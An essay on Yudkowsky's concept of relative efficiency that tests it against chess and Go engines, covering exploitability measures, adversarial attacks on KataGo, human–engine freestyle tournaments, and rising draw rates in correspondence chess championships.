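# Superhuman Chess and Go Engines as Tests of Relative Efficiency

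## What relative efficiency means and how game engines test it

An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it makes no errors there that the observer could systematically predict. The agent may still be wrong, even often, as long as the observer cannot tell beforehand which way its estimates will err or name a better strategy than the one it chose.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea of relative efficiency in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much of his writing on making advanced AI safe. He wanted a compact way to state what people should expect of a machine far more capable than they are. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to find any tactic a human can think of. Nobody had built such a machine, but programs that play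 chess and Go, usually called engines, had already surpassed people at those games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Board games are a good test of relative efficiency because they have fixed rules, an agreed goal and a complete record of every move. In chess, the best engines no longer seem to play much better with human help, and players accept an engine's evaluation of a position as final. In Go, however, amateurs have beaten superhuman programs by steering them into positions they misjudge.

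### The two definitions and their qualifiers

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky divides the property in two. Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. If e is the agent's estimate of some quantity x, then for an observer who knows e and everything else at his disposal,

E(x − e) = 0

where E is the observer's own expectation. His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact figure, but we should not find ourselves believing that it will guess 10% too high, because any reasoning that led us to expect the overestimate would also be open to the machine, which could correct for it. The model for this is the efficient market hypothesis in economics, on which the price of a heavily traded share may turn out wrong although hardly anyone can say in advance in which direction.

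Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. Write U for the agent's own measure of success, a for the strategy it chose, and o for the best strategy the observer can name for the same goal in the same domain. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to that observer if

E[U(a)] ≥ E[U(o)]

A beginner can name every legal move in a chess position, and one of them may well be better than the engine's. The inequality is therefore interesting only if o is the move the observer would choose, and if he can beat the agent's choice with some regularity rather than by one lucky guess.

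Yudkowsky draws a practical rule from this. If someone predicts that an efficient agent will follow a strategy X, and we can think of a strategy Y that seems to serve the agent's goal better, we should expect the agent not to follow X. If it does follow X, either Y had a flaw we missed or X was worth more than we thought.

Both definitions carry three qualifiers, and most confusion about efficiency comes from dropping one of them. Efficiency is relative to a particular observer. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the former world champion Magnus Carlsen as its example. Carlsen is efficient relative to most chess players, who cannot find better moves than his without help, but not relative to Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The gap in skill must also be so wide that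 when a move looks bad to you, you doubt your own analysis. An opponent only somewhat better than you will usually win but will still make blunders that you correctly recognize.

Efficiency also holds only within a domain, which might be every legal chess position or just those that arise in games between strong players. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* contains a blocked position that a person can easily recognize as a draw but Stockfish scores as winning for White. This counts against the engine if the domain is every legal position, but whether it counts in the narrower domain depends on how often such positions come up in play.

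The last qualifier is the agent's goal, which may differ from the observer's. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with the match against Lee. AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning, so a win by half a point was as good as a win by fifty. Professionals commenting on the first two games looked at visible territory, thought the positions were even or better for Lee, and thought some of AlphaGo's moves were mistakes. But giving up points to make victory safer is a mistake only if the goal is to maximize points. Anyone who claims to have found a better move therefore has to show that it better serves the program's goal.

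Yudkowsky published these remarks while AlphaGo was winning the third game. After it played strangely and lost the fourth, he added that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few really were stupid. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart without a stronger program to consult.

### What the Arbital article claims about chess

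Yudkowsky's article makes the cautious claim that even chess programs far stronger than any human are not yet so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. If someone says they have found a better move than the engine's, we do not dismiss the idea out of hand. The article's bolder claim is that an ordinary person, as opposed to a grandmaster with hours to think, should treat a modern chess program as efficient. Such a person will never see it make a mistake that he can understand as a mistake. He should explain its moves only as those that give the best chance of winning, not by a habit such as a fondness for moving pawns.

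The statements are compatible because they concern different observers. An ordinary player has no basis for correcting the engine, but humanity as a whole may have some, since it includes grandmasters with time to analyze positions.

Yudkowsky went further in his piece on AlphaGo, where he wrote that machine chess had been free of such bugs for years, and that he would laugh at any suggestion that even the smartest human could see a flaw in its play with the naked eye. The phrase "naked eye" may explain part of the difference between the two texts, since a person might find a flaw in an afternoon of analysis that they would miss at a glance. But the texts still give different impressions of how much a strong grandmaster could still contribute, and only evidence from play can decide between them.

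The article has no date, but a companion entry, *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), was last edited on 9 June 2016, which places the group of texts in roughly that period. They describe engines older than today's. The Go engine KataGo appeared in 2019, and Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network in 2020. The cautious remark about chess may be out of date. The most serious evidence against efficiency in Go emerged years after Yudkowsky wrote.

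### How engines choose a move

An engine searches ahead from the position on the board, generating the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. This tree of variations soon grows too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some point and assigns a number, called the evaluation, to each position it has reached. A chess engine such as Stockfish then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and skips branches that cannot affect the outcome. This gives each available move a score, which chess engines express in pawns.

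Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, and people long failed to find a simple formula for who is ahead in a position. The engines that surpassed humans use neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine at the time of the study. KataGo's network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

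Monte-Carlo tree search combines the two. It builds a tree of variations one position at a time. Each pass, called a visit, starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a new one. The rule for choosing these moves favours those with good results so far, those to which the policy head gives a high probability, and those the search has rarely tried. The network then evaluates the new position, and the result updates the averages of all the moves that led to it. Once the allotted visits run out, the engine normally plays the move that received most of them. The number of visits therefore measures how much the engine searches before it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

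The network learns by self-play, from games against copies of itself. The policy head learns to imitate the outcome of the tree search, and the value head learns to predict who won. Search finds better moves than the raw policy does, so imitating it makes the policy stronger, which in turn makes the next search stronger.

Yudkowsky notes that an instrumentally efficient agent must be able to search at least as wide a space of strategies as people can. A game engine may not meet this condition. Monte-Carlo tree search can reach any legal move in principle, but it almost never visits a move to which the policy head gives a tiny probability. Self-play will correct the policy only if copies of the program lead each other into positions where that move matters. If they never do, neither the policy head nor the value head learns anything reliable about such positions, even if the engine is strong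 everywhere else.

### Perfect play and winning on average

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* distinguishes efficiency from perfect play, though people often confuse the two. An AI is superhuman in a domain when it always beats people, efficient when human advice adds nothing to its performance, and optimal when no better play is possible. Computer checkers has been optimal since 2007. A person can quickly learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal but not superhuman.

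Chess and Go engines are not optimal, since new versions keep beating old ones. An error that only a stronger engine can find does not make an engine less efficient relative to people. Perfect play does not guarantee relative efficiency, at least if the goal is to score as many points as possible against a fallible opponent. In a drawn position, several moves may preserve the draw, and a person may know which of them would be hardest for a human opponent to handle.

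Winning on average is a different matter again, and the usual measure of it is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A in a game between them is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For a player rated 800 points below the opponent, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), just under 1%. Over a hundred games that amounts to a single win or two draws. The essay on Stockfish gives the engine a rating of about 3700 and the human record as 2882, a gap of 818 points, for which the formula yields 0.9%.

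These figures are less precise than they look, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and people mostly against other people. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, match results rank players only relative to one another, and the order can depend on who else is in the pool. The more important limitation here is that ratings summarize game results and don't measure the quality of individual moves, so a grandmaster could correctly identify one inferior engine move in each of a hundred games and still lose them all.

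Elo also assigns each player a single number, which rules out circles where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. If A scores 90% against B, and B scores 90% against C, the formula implies that A will score almost 99% against C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, and Wang and colleagues found a similar circle in Go. Their program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the program loses to most amateurs. On Yudkowsky's scale, an AI with strange weak spots in a rich domain can still be strongly superhuman, even shocking human masters, while sometimes playing moves that those masters can see are wrong.

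### Exploitability

Game theorists have a stricter measure, exploitability: how much more than the game's fair value the best possible opponent could win from a fixed player. Timbers and colleagues define it through the best response, which is the strategy that does best against one particular opponent. Let V be the value of the game to a player when both sides play perfectly, and v(p, q) the average result of a player with strategy p against an opponent with strategy q. The best response b(p) is whichever q makes v(p, q) smallest. Then

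exploitability of p = V − v(p, b(p))

and for a game with two different seats, such as White and Black, they average the figure over both.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can come out ahead of every opponent he meets and still be as exploitable as possible. If the members of a club all play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a newcomer who always plays rock gains an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round against any of them. But against an opponent who always plays paper, he loses a point every round. Since the fair value of the game is zero, his exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but also averages zero points against the club.

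The second player also shows that an agent can be unexploitable without being efficient. If she wants to win as much as she can from these opponents, anyone who has noticed their habit can name a better strategy, which is to play rock.

Something very like the newcomer's position has occurred in serious competition. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested some of the best poker programs of the time against an opponent that had access to each program's strategy. The opponent used that strategy to work out which cards the program was likely to hold, and looked one action ahead. The top three programs in that year's main computer competition had finished less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folds every hand loses a big blind in one seat and half of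 one in the other, or 750 thousandths on average. Every competition program they tested lost more to this opponent than it would have lost by folding every hand. The true best response would do at least as well as this opponent, so the measured losses are a lower bound on how much each program could lose.

Exploitability alone is too coarse a measure for chess and Go. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and if any line of play beats a fixed, deterministic program, the best response beats it every time. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is therefore as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose asking instead how hard the exploit is to find. They hold the program under study fixed and use search and reinforcement learning to train a second program solely to beat it.

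They tried this on their own versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of the program but failed against later ones. This is weak evidence that the later versions were robust, because the attacker never beat them and so had no wins to learn from, and the chess program was much weaker than the higher levels of Stockfish.

In Go, the attacker succeeded however much the victim searched, although the exploit took longer to learn when the victim searched more. The attacker filled most of the board and steered the game to a final position that the victim's value head scored as a certain win but that was a loss under the test's rules. The victim's policy head gave a very low probability to passing, the move that ends the game, so the search barely explored what would follow a pass until the last moment. In one case, the search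 lowered the estimated chance of winning after a pass from 1.0 to 0.23, but passing had already collected so many visits that the program passed anyway.

Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones and counted the game as a win for the victim program. Whether the result is evidence against the program therefore depends on which rules define the domain.

An exploit that a computer finds in this way does not by itself show that the victim is inefficient relative to humans. The attacker trained on large amounts of hardware and could query the victim's network during its search. If no human could find the exploit, or carry it out after seeing it, the victim would be exploitable but still efficient relative to them.

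### Four tests

For an actual engine, the definitions come down to four questions:

1. Does human help raise the engine's results?
2. Can a person name a better move than the engine's?
3. Can a person predict an error in the engine's evaluation?
4. Can a person beat the engine?

Testing whether human help improves an engine's play directly applies the criterion on Yudkowsky's scale. The usual experiment is a match between an engine and a centaur, a team of a person and one or more engines in which the person makes the final decision on each move. If the team does better than its engines would alone with the same computing time, the person must be contributing something. An even result is harder to interpret, because a normal tournament has too few games to detect the contribution of a person who rescues one game in five hundred. In 2016 Yudkowsky placed chess "somewhere around" the efficient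 level on the ground that centaurs were starting to lose to pure machines, but he attached a note asking for a citation, and his own support was that he had found little recent news of centaur events.

A person can test an engine's instrumental efficiency by trying to name a better move than the one it chose. The proposed move then has to be checked, often with another engine or with the same engine given more time, but neither check will reveal a mistake that all engines share. Chess positions with seven pieces or fewer are an exception, because databases give their exact results. In other positions, the person has to supply an analysis that convinces others, or play the move and see what happens.

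To show an epistemic failure, a person has to predict which way the engine's evaluation will be wrong, for example that it will overrate the side with more material in a certain kind of blocked position. Someone might do this reliably and still never beat the engine, because knowing about the error helps little if such positions seldom arise.

Wins over the engine need the most careful interpretation. One win in a hundred games is about what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 800 points lower. Repeated wins with a plan announced beforehand are stronger evidence that the engine is not efficient relative to the person, who has both predicted its errors and chosen better moves than it did. A long run of losses does not settle whether the engine is efficient relative to the person.

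All four answers depend on what help the person has. A professional playing unaided and an amateur who has memorized a plan that a computer discovered are different observers. An engine could be efficient relative to the professional but not relative to the amateur, even though the professional would easily beat the amateur.

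## Human–engine teams in chess, 1998 to 2026

Garry Kasparov proposed the first competitions for human–engine teams soon after he lost to Deep Blue. He called the format Advanced Chess and tried it in June 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, where each player could consult a computer during play. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. He later said the result was closer because the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

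The match could not show whether a person improves on an engine, because each side consisted of one person and one engine. Few people would have asked that question in the 1990s. Edwards (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that as late as 1996 the engines on public sale were too weak to have much influence on correspondence chess, in which players take days or weeks per move. Ten years later engines were stronger than any human, and the person's contribution now needed justifying. To measure it, organizers had to enter teams and unaided engines in the same tournament.

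### The Freestyle tournaments

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, on a server run by the German company ChessBase. They were called PAL/CSS Freestyle, after the sponsor and the magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*, which organized them. Entrants could use any help they liked, and an engine could also play on its own. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes for the game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

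About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier of the first event, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Grandmasters and the best-known computer teams joined for the main section in June 2005. The favourites included Hydra, a chess computer with custom hardware. It had two entries, one running on 16 processors and the other on 32. Both went out before the quarter-finals, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the shock of the event.

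ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were amateurs with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and several engines, and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Without engines, the Elo formula would give the higher-rated of the two an expected score of less than 1% against an opponent rated 2500, a typical rating for a grandmaster.

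In a 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a general rule from this result, and people have repeated it ever since. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He used "process" to mean how a team directs its computers, such as which lines it makes them examine deeply.

The formula fits the 2005 result, but one knockout tournament contains too few games to establish it. The source of the advantage is also unclear. Three computers running different engines will sometimes disagree, which is a sign that the position needs more time. A simple program could also compare their answers. If comparing engines won the tournament, the amateurs' contribution was a good way to combine engines rather than a better understanding of chess than an engine has.

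Later events were less one-sided. In June 2007 Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, came first among 112 participants in the main section of the sixth tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it finished sixth of ten in the final. The winners, Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, were strong players themselves, both international masters (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Vasik Rajlich had also written Rybka, the leading engine of the time, and had won the third event.

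Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who organized and reported on freestyle events, later reviewed the whole series in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). He answered "yes, but..." to the question of whether teams were better than engines in those years. Teams did better overall, but their advantage was clearer in round-robin tournaments, where they had time to prepare for known opponents, than in open events, where pairings were made at short notice. Unaided engines also drew a relatively high number of games against teams, particularly with White.

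### Judging the moves instead of the results

Tournament results show only who won, and each entrant in a freestyle event plays few games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to learn more from the same tournaments by grading every move. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he collected 4,374 performances from freestyle events, computer tournaments, correspondence championships and the Advanced Chess matches at León. Each performance was roughly one entrant's games in one event and had to contain at least 100 moves. Regan analyzed them all with Stockfish 4, a new engine at the time.

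Regan used three measures of the quality of play. Move-matching is the percentage of moves that coincide with Stockfish's first choice. Average error is how much worse, in pawns, Stockfish rates the moves played than its own choices. Scaled error adjusts for players making larger errors when one side is already well ahead. For the two error measures, he left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

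The fairest comparison in the study is between 850 team performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. Ranked by move-matching, the teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, they did slightly worse than the engines.

These results seem to contradict each other, and the error measures deserve more weight. Move-matching is a doubtful way to find a human contribution, because that contribution would be a move an engine would not have chosen. If a person overrules the engine and finds a better move than Stockfish's first choice, the move counts as a mismatch under Regan's measure. When two moves are equally good, only the one Stockfish ranks first counts as a match, whereas average error at least scores both the same.

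A team that consults several engines and follows the majority filters out each program's odd preferences, so its moves will tend to match those of another strong engine. This could raise its matching score even if nobody on the team contributed any chess ideas. An earlier version of Regan's study had a related problem, because it used Rybka 3 as the judge and many of the teams had played with Rybka. He redid the work with Stockfish partly for that reason.

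The judging engine also had much less time than the players, rarely more than 20 seconds a move on a single processor thread. Regan compares it to a net that can measure the density of particles in water even though most slip through. This defence is reasonable if the moves the engine misjudges are spread evenly among the entrants. But if people help mainly in positions that engines misjudge at first, the engine will fail to recognise the teams' best moves and will count some of them as errors.

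The comparison also has a bias, or at least an imbalance, in the other direction. The engines' good results on the error measures came mainly from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests and ranks engines, at a slower time limit of two hours for the first 40 moves, with more time afterwards. Some engines therefore had considerably more time per move than the teams they were compared with in Regan's tables. The study shows that team play differed from engine play in 2005–2008, but not that the teams' moves were better.

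### The last tournaments with both teams and engines

By 2014 engines had improved greatly, and a new tournament, the Freestyle Battle on the InfinityChess server, offered a more direct test. Thirty invited entrants played a round-robin, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, each entrant could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically from a prepared library of openings. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always used engines alone, and the other 12 switched at least occasionally.

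Nickel published the scores between the groups after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against unaided engines, the teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a total of 53.5 to 42.5. However, the teams had White in 54 of those games, and they scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. The average of those two figures, which corrects for the extra games with White, is 54.4%, or a lead of about 31 points by the Elo formula. In a sample of this size, chance typically shifts the score by about three percentage points either way, so the lead suggests that the teams were stronger, but it could be luck.

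The teams' results also depended on which engine they faced. Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on strong hardware with up to 20 processor cores per chip, played 30 of the 96 games, winning 4, drawing 22 and losing 4. The teams scored 58% against the other engines. Stockfish, the most common of these, won 8 games against teams and lost 14.

Nickel lists what people could contribute, little of which is chess insight in the ordinary sense. They could spend more time on critical positions, compare programs, and choose among moves that the engines rated equal. They could also aim for types of position they knew the opposing engine played badly. But they lost time operating the programs and sometimes entered the wrong move. An engine playing alone kept calculating throughout its opponent's thinking time.

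One game from the tournament shows how a second engine could help a player more than another person's opinion. A player with a winning attack traded queens instead, because his engines scored the winning move as a draw or worse. His opponent, who was running Komodo, saw the danger on his own screen during the game. In later tests on a standard computer, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the win, while Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to rate the move even slightly above the alternatives.

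Human–engine teams, or centaurs, took the top two places in the Freestyle Battle 2014, but most of the field were centaurs, so we should expect them near the top even if the humans contributed nothing. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that Anson Williams won under the name Intagrand and Alvin Alcala came second as Maximus. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) adds that Williams had three helpers, including a specialist in opening libraries, whereas Alcala worked alone.

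Three years later the same server held a larger event, the Ultimate Challenge, in which the difference had disappeared. After about 20 rounds, a participant who posts as Ozymandias published a table of performance ratings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, separating the games each entrant played as a centaur from those an engine played alone. Among entrants with a full set of games, the top two results were 2600 for zor and 2594 for soloman, both with engines playing alone. The next two were centaurs, at 2589 and 2588.

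The team entries in Ozymandias's table add up to 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49.3%. Without two teams that lost often, the figure is 50.6%. Games between two teams always average 50%, which hides part of any real difference, and Ozymandias changed a few results where he thought a slip had decided the game. Even with these reservations, it is hard to find a human advantage in the table. In an earlier post, he put the share of draws at 89%.

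When someone did win a freestyle game, it was often because of a mishap rather than superior understanding. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* describes games in which one side entered the wrong move, an engine had a bug, or a player short of time resigned because he wrongly thought he had blundered. Such mistakes make the person a liability, and an unattended engine avoids most of them.

### Correspondence chess

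Human–engine teams still compete in large numbers in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in its world championship finals typically have 50 days for every ten moves. If a person needs time to direct an engine well, we would expect to see the benefit in these games.

Draws have become steadily more common in the finals. CCLA, the American correspondence chess league, has published the results of the first 32 finals. For the most recent finals, the figures in the table below come from the federation's own reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025, 2026).

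| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 18th | 2003–05 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
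| 34th | 2024– | about 57 so far | all | 100% |

The last few rows understate the change. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games. He seems to have given up on the event rather than been outplayed, since a member of the US Chess forum ran a couple of the lost games through Stockfish and found the final positions even (*USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*). Only 4 of the other 120 games had a winner.

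Jon Edwards became correspondence chess champion with two wins and 14 draws. MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reports that three others also scored nine points, and a tie-break decided the title. Edwards acknowledges his luck and writes that one win came from a clerical error. The other appears to have come against an opponent who abandoned the tournament.

Ten players received wins in the 33rd final because their opponent, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The other 126 games were draws, and those ten players now share the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players and 105 games. Tani reports that 54% of the games had finished by 23 August 2026, all as draws. The 35th final is due to start in 2027.

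Correspondence players generally deny that their engines do everything. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards 2023), the new champion rejects the suggestion that the best computers simply won. He argues that people still supply long-term plans in positions with a fixed pawn structure, where engines fall short, and that the engines then check those plans. But his main example, a game from the final with a long series of manoeuvres of this kind, ended in a draw, like most of the other games in the final.

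Wolff Morrow, one of the leading American players, made a similar case in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). Morrow was still using a computer he had owned since 2008. He said a player who merely repeated an engine's choices would get a fairly decent rating but not reach the top. He made the engine analyze moves that neither he nor it had looked at yet, sorted the candidates by type of piece, and then chose one, sometimes passing over the move the engine rated highest. He also thought the opening had become the most important part of the game, and he searched his opponents' past games for lines that nobody had properly tested against them.

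Such research takes diligence more than over-the-board strength. Edwards, too, prepared for his final by playing through all his opponents' games, as he told Carter (2023) in *GM Jon Edwards, 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. A reader commenting on Morrow's interview said that Anson Williams, the freestyle champion, had been a 1600-rated player.

Even if an engine's moves are flawless, studying an opponent can help a player choose, from several equally sound openings, one that the opponent handles badly. This advantage shrinks as opponents consult better engines. Morrow already saw this happening in 2018, when he predicted that within 25 years a careful player with a good database and the strongest engine would effectively never lose.

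### What the draws hide

The results in the table do not establish that people now add nothing. A typical version of that argument appears in the *ELO rating* discussion on the chess site Lichess, where one participant cites the finals as proof that humans are no longer a factor in high-level engine play.

Every player in a final uses an engine. If each of them made their engine slightly stronger, by about the same amount, they would still draw with one another. The draws show that the teams are close in strength, or that none of them makes losing mistakes, but not how any of them would do against an engine alone.

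Draws can also keep large differences in reliability from showing in the standings. Suppose one team makes a losing mistake in one game out of 100 and another in one out of 1,000. In a final where each team plays 16 games, the less reliable team would have an 85% chance of finishing without a loss, against 98% for the other.

Engine developers had the same difficulty, since nearly every game between newer and older engines would be drawn from the normal starting position. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for unaided engines, therefore starts its games from unbalanced opening positions, and each pair of engines plays each position twice, once from each side. An engine that wins with the advantage and draws without it has outplayed its opponent. Newer engines still beat older ones under these conditions.

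The draws in correspondence finals do not prove that a person adds nothing, because the same argument would show that a better engine adds nothing, which is false. Draws limit how high results can go, so improvements of any kind may not show up in them.

In a survey described in ChessBase's *How many points should you get for a draw?*, 78.8% of respondents from the federation called the rising number of draws a major problem. Nickel (2015) had proposed in *Correspondence Chess* that a player who stalemates the opponent or keeps an extra piece at the end should get three quarters of a point. A newer system, which readers debated under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025), splits the points of a draw 3–1 in favour of a player with more material. Finer scoring would separate players more often, but it would also change the goal of the game.

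The federation has also agreed to an unrated trial with unbalanced openings in the style of TCEC. Members of a computer chess forum discussed the trial in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws*. The trial keeps the ordinary goal of the game and should produce more wins, but as long as only teams take part, it will measure differences between teams.

No world championship final has included an unaided engine as a control, and the federation's rules require players to decide their own moves. In the Lichess discussion, someone suggested entering federation events and playing whatever Stockfish recommends after three minutes. He expected this to produce only draws, and knew of nobody willing to make the effort. A run of draws against the best teams would show that their human members could not add enough to win from the normal starting position. Matches from unbalanced openings between a team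 and its own engine, on the same hardware, would be a stricter test.

The same thread includes an example of human involvement making play worse. One participant presented a loss in a qualifying tournament as evidence that engines can still improve. Another replied that even a weak version of Stockfish, running in a web browser, immediately flags the losing move as a blunder. If he is right, the player either ignored his engine or didn't consult it. A fair estimate of what people add to engines must also count losses like this one.

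### Whether hardware could replace the human

Some people accept that a person may still add a little to an engine's strength but argue that this no longer matters, because anyone could get the same improvement by buying more processors.

The freestyle results offer some evidence that stronger hardware helped. In 2014, Cryptic scored evenly against the human–engine teams with strong hardware and no human help during the games, while engines on more ordinary machines mostly did worse. In 2007, Mission Control finished ahead of 111 other entrants with 32 processors. But Hydra also had 32 processors in 2005, and it was eliminated from a tournament that two amateurs won with three computers. Morrow reached the American top ten in correspondence chess on a ten-year-old machine. None of these cases isolates the effect of hardware, because the entrants also differed in their engines and preparation.

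Nickel noticed in 2014 that extra hardware was becoming less decisive. By then, standard four-core computers handled without error many positions that had once required a much faster machine, and he thought this was one reason for the growing number of draws. When both sides already find the drawing moves, more processors or a skilled operator can change few results.

The hardware argument works well for deciding how to spend money on winning chess games, but it is weaker as an argument about relative efficiency. If a person can reliably improve Stockfish's choices on a given machine, Stockfish on that machine is not efficient relative to that person, even if it would be on a machine ten times as fast. The team could also buy the faster machine, and the question would then be whether the person could still improve Stockfish's play.

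The first test is whether human help raises an engine's results. Between 2005 and 2008 it probably did, although much of that help was managing several engines. The advantage was small and statistically uncertain in 2014, and by 2017 it was too small to detect. Engines have since become much stronger, which makes a large human contribution unlikely, but no published competition has measured any remaining advantage. Yudkowsky's tentative judgement in 2016 that chess had reached roughly the efficient level therefore looks reasonable for ordinary competitive play, although tournament standings would not reveal rare positions in which a person sees further than the engine.

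## Chess moves where people overruled the engine

We have to look at individual games to find positions in which a person chose better than an engine. Jon Edwards, the correspondence champion, presents some of the clearest candidates in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He describes three games in which he thinks his play went beyond what the engines of the time could calculate. He won two and drew the third.

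### Edwards against Cruzado Duenas

Edwards played White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, a correspondence player rated 2594. After 20 moves they reached a position already discussed in a 2014 book on the Sicilian Defence. Each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop moved on the light squares and Black's on the dark squares, so neither could capture the other.

The book gave only one move for White, castling on move 21 (written 21.0-0). Engines of the time favoured this move, which wins a pawn and leads to an ending with queens and bishops. But Black can block White's pawns with pieces on dark squares, where White's bishop can't dislodge them, and Edwards considers the ending a complete draw despite the extra pawn.

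He played 21.Rb5 instead, and Black exchanged rooks on that square. A few moves later each side had five pawns, so White had no material advantage. But he had a pawn on the b-file that no black pawn could stop, and each side still had a rook. Rooks matter a great deal in such endings because the attacker can use rook, king and bishop together to attack squares the defender's bishop cannot protect.

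Black's king stayed close to the b-pawn while White's king advanced through the light squares d5 and e6. It then went around behind the black pawns and captured one on h5 on move 66. Black took a pawn back but soon lost two more in the centre and resigned after White's 77th move.

An engine of that period was unlikely to choose 21.Rb5. If White castled, he still had his extra pawn wherever the search stopped, and the evaluation counted it in his favor even though it was useless. Searching a few moves further would not have changed this. The benefit of 21.Rb5 came some 45 moves later, far beyond the search's depth.

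Edwards does not name the engines or give their scores. His one win also cannot prove that 21.Rb5 wins by force, because his opponent may have defended badly during the next 56 moves. But Edwards had prepared the move before the game for a reason he could state, and the game went as he had reasoned it would.

### A bishop move the engine rejected for days

The second game is better evidence, because an engine eventually confirmed the move. Edwards played the game in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 he put his bishop on d3, which appears to lose a knight. In the critical line, White's knight goes to a4 to attack the black queen, and three moves later Black traps the knight there by pushing a pawn to b5.

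White can then sacrifice a bishop with 16.Bxh7+, which draws the black king into the open. The queen checks on h5, a rook moves across to the h-file, and Black cannot avoid mate without ruinous losses. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) recalls that his computer kept rating 12.Bd3 a blunder for days. When he entered the moves up to the sacrifice and restarted the engine from there, it found that White was winning, but only at very high search depth.

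Edwards suspects that engines avoid lines that look lost early in the analysis. To save time, engines roughly do this, searching less deeply after a move that scores badly in a shallow search than after a promising one. The rule works well for nearly all moves, but here White seems to have lost a piece by move 15, and the point of the idea comes on move 16.

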